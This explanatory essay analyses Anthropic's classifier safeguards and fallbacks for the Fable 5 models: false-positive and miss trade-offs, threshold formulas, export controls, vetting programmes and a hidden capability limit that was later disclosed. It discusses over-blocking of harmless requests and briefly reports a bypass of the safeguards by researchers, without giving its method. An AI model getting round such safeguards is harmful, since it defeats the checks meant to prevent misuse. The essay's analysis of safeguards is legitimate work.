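Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners, but has different safeguards. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training on its answers. When a classifier fired in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic no longer trusted so narrow a filter, partly because Fable 5 could do real scientific work. For example, it could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's shell, which helps in designing gene therapies but could also help somebody design a dangerous virus. Separating such uses takes a precise classifier, and building one would have delayed the release. Anthropic acknowledges in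 its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 that it put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

The safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, although the rate for biology sessions must have been far higher.

Anthropic later estimated that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This is a fairly good defence of the wide margin, because a delay would have left people with biology questions using Opus 4.8 anyway and made everyone else wait for the stronger model. The defence is weaker for software that uses Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, where flagged requests were refused unless the developer had set up a fallback.

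### More coding requests blocked in July

On June 12 the US government applied export controls to both models, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cybersecurity classifier.

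Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. This safety margin is counted in requests instead of points on a score. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin also means that people who get slightly past the classifier reach only requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic believes the Amazon result fell within this margin, because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

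The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. By Anthropic's own account, the new classifier prevented little harm, but it may have helped to get the export controls lifted.

Some users thought the returned model had become less intelligent. The software blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that outside testers needed a day to find the cause. A classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, while the model itself was unchanged.

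### Fewer biology fallbacks in August

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead of Fable 5, across the company's products. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution (its list of permitted and forbidden content) to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new data. Questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework now reach Fable 5 far more often. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

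An 85% cut in biology fallbacks can have very different effects on total fallbacks, because the other classifiers keep firing. If they fire as often as before, the total falls by 85% of biology's share:

| Biology's share of a product's fallbacks (illustrative) | Fall in total fallbacks |
|---|---|
| 80% | 68% |
| 65% | 55% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 8% | 7% |

A chat app where many people ask about their health would probably be near the top of this table. A coding tool, where most flags are likely to concern cybersecurity, would be near the bottom.

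Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it described the figure as the drop in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as the drop in fallbacks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

Suppose 20 of every 100 fallbacks at launch were for harmful or dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad ends), and people send the same requests as before. If the 85% cut applies only to the 80 harmless fallbacks, 12 of those remain, for a total of 32 if the classifier still catches the other 20. If the cut applies to all 100, only 15 remain, so at least five requests that Anthropic still wants to block now get through.

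Going by the August description, the update could have avoided new misses only if at most 15% of the launch fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic still wants to block. That is plausible for a filter that caught nearly every biology question from the general public, but the announcement doesn't include the percentage.

### A new definition in September

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives from its cybersecurity safeguards. The same announcement also reported about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool. The two figures measure different things because the rules had changed. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 had to leave to Opus 4.8. Blocking such a search was correct under the old rules, so allowing it reduces interventions without reducing false positives.

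The new rule is reasonable because defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. Fable 5.1 therefore still hands over searches of compiled programs, along with penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system) and exploit writing.

A better classifier, a looser threshold or a narrower definition of harm can each reduce the number of blocked requests. The table uses invented numbers to show how each could reduce blocks from 600 to 410 among 1,000 requests. Under the old definition, 400 of the requests should be blocked and 600 are harmless. The narrower definition permits 200 of those 400.

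| Change | Blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Missed, old definition | Missed, definition in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 220 | 20 of 400 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Better classifier | 410 | 30 | 20 of 400 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Looser threshold | 410 | 110 | 100 of 400 (25%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Narrower definition | 410 | 220 | 210 of 400 (53%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

Users would see the same fall of about a third in every case. Only the better classifier reduces false alarms without increasing misses. The looser threshold lets through five times as many requests that should be blocked. With the narrower definition, the miss rate looks unchanged unless somebody also measures it under the old rules. Narrowing the definition is a policy decision and shouldn't count as a technical improvement, though the 200 newly permitted requests may do more good than harm.

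### What Anthropic has published about misses

An outsider would need miss rates from before and after the change, measured on the same requests and under the same definition, to tell these explanations apart. The August announcement includes none for biology. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but "generally" could mean 90% or 99.9%. Anthropic credits a classifier that is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, but it had also rewritten the rules, and its diagram shows the boundary moving towards dual-use content. All three explanations could therefore have contributed to the 85%.

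There is more evidence for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports recall on harmful examples and states that the new classifiers "fully saturate" the test. That is a good result, but a saturated test is poor at detecting a looser threshold. If the examples are all obviously harmful, the threshold could be loosened a lot before the classifier missed any of them.

A separate test used coding sessions that a language model had judged to be purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5. The safeguards never targeted much of this work, such as fixing known vulnerabilities, so the new permission to search for vulnerabilities probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Together with the high recall, this suggests that the classifier improved or that the old threshold was stricter than necessary.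 A test on borderline requests, with both versions judged by the old rules, would show which explanation is correct.

Anthropic kept a wider margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is more capable at cybersecurity. This fits the rule of setting a threshold by how bad each kind of error is, since each harmful request that gets through can do more damage with a more capable model.

### What a fallback does to the best threshold

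The same rule explains why a fallback justifies a wider margin than a refusal does. In the earlier example, a wrongful refusal cost 1, a missed harmful request cost 99, and the threshold was 1%. A fallback costs the user less, but the weaker model may still give some help to a harmful request. Let k be the cost of sending a harmless request to the weaker model, r the harm that model does by answering a harmful one, and c_leak the harm the stronger model would do. The system should then fall back when the risk p satisfies

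p > k / (k + c_leak − r)

With k = 0.2, r = 20 and c_leak = 99, the threshold is 0.2/79.2, or about 0.25%, a quarter of the threshold for refusals. For a request with a 0.5% risk, the expected loss is 0.50 if Fable 5 answers, 0.30 if the weaker model answers and 1.00 if neither does.

A threshold that suits Anthropic's apps is therefore too strict for software that gets a refusal instead of a fallback. Anthropic lets developers turn on a fallback, which is better than refusing everything above 0.25%.

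The choice of fallback model affects both k and r. A stronger model gives harmless users better answers, but it may also give harmful users more help. If the fallback could do as much harm as Fable 5, the formula would give a threshold of 100% and falling back would be pointless. Fable 5.1 sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5 but flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that, as a result, Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

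Benchmarks give a rough idea of k. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. paddo points out that Anthropic attributes this 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Some of the gap may be chance variation between runs.

Suppose the weaker model would solve 40% of the interrupted tasks and Mythos 5.1 would solve 60.9%. The five-point gap would then mean that the safeguards interrupted about a quarter of the tasks. Refusing those tasks outright would have lowered the score by about 15 points instead of five.

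According to paddo, every successful attack in the system card's attack tests ran on the fallback model. A false alarm may therefore move a harmless user to a model that is easier to attack, and the formula doesn't include that risk.

### Blocked questions and a hidden safeguard

Users complained most about the safeguards reacting to ordinary questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Access versus catastrophe’* that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. One observer joked in August that Fable 5 still refused to explain how babies are made. Interrupting a task does more harm than giving a slightly worse answer, especially if the model has been working for hours.

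Anthropic replied that it had expected the frustration and accepted it because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The August update fixed many everyday cases but did little for virologists and toxicologists, whose work looks most like the misuse Anthropic fears.

The safeguards also complicated model testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer itself. Testers who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with the weaker model's work.

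A more serious complaint concerned a safeguard that limited Fable 5's help with building advanced AI models, such as designing the chips or training systems for them. Anthropic had designed the safeguard to be invisible to users, as the original version of the *System Card* disclosed. A researcher who got a poor answer therefore couldn't tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had held it back.

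Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the limits. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. Secrecy therefore allowed a smaller margin, but it also prevented users from reporting false alarms, so the only evidence that they were rare came from Anthropic. Two days after the launch, Anthropic called hiding the limits "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and replaced them with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

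### Different margins for different users

A toxicologist and a poisoner may send exactly the same question, so even a better text classifier can't tell them apart without information about the user. Suppose a request from the general public has a 5% chance of harmful intent, and vetting divides the odds by 50. The odds fall from 1:19 to 1:950, a probability of about 0.1%. With a threshold of 0.25%, the system would send the member of the public to the weaker model and let the vetted toxicologist use the stronger one.

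If the classifier sees only the text, an engineer can get the same result by raising the threshold for vetted users from 0.25% to about 11%. That threshold should arguably be even higher, because the weaker model may be useless for a toxicologist's work.

At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards to partners in Project Glasswing, a group that defends critical software. By September, it had two programs that took applications. The Life Sciences Verification Program relaxed the biology safeguards for approved professionals and left the others in place. The Cyber Verification Program gave security teams certain weaker models with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos models to it.

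Anthropic can also vary the margin by product. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that Mythos 5 would power Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes for people to review. Through the tool, customers benefit from the stronger model without getting unrestricted access to it.

Fable 5.2, released in November, kept this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable still has strong safeguards in both areas and that the company had recently expanded both programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that security teams can now apply for Mythos 5.2 itself.

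Vetting can wrongly exclude qualified people. When Mythos 5.1 launched, for example, researchers outside the US couldn't get it because Anthropic had opened it only to a set of US organisations. Vetting can also approve the wrong person, or somebody can steal an approved account. The looser threshold then applies to every request from that account, so a single vetting error can let through far more than a single classifier error.
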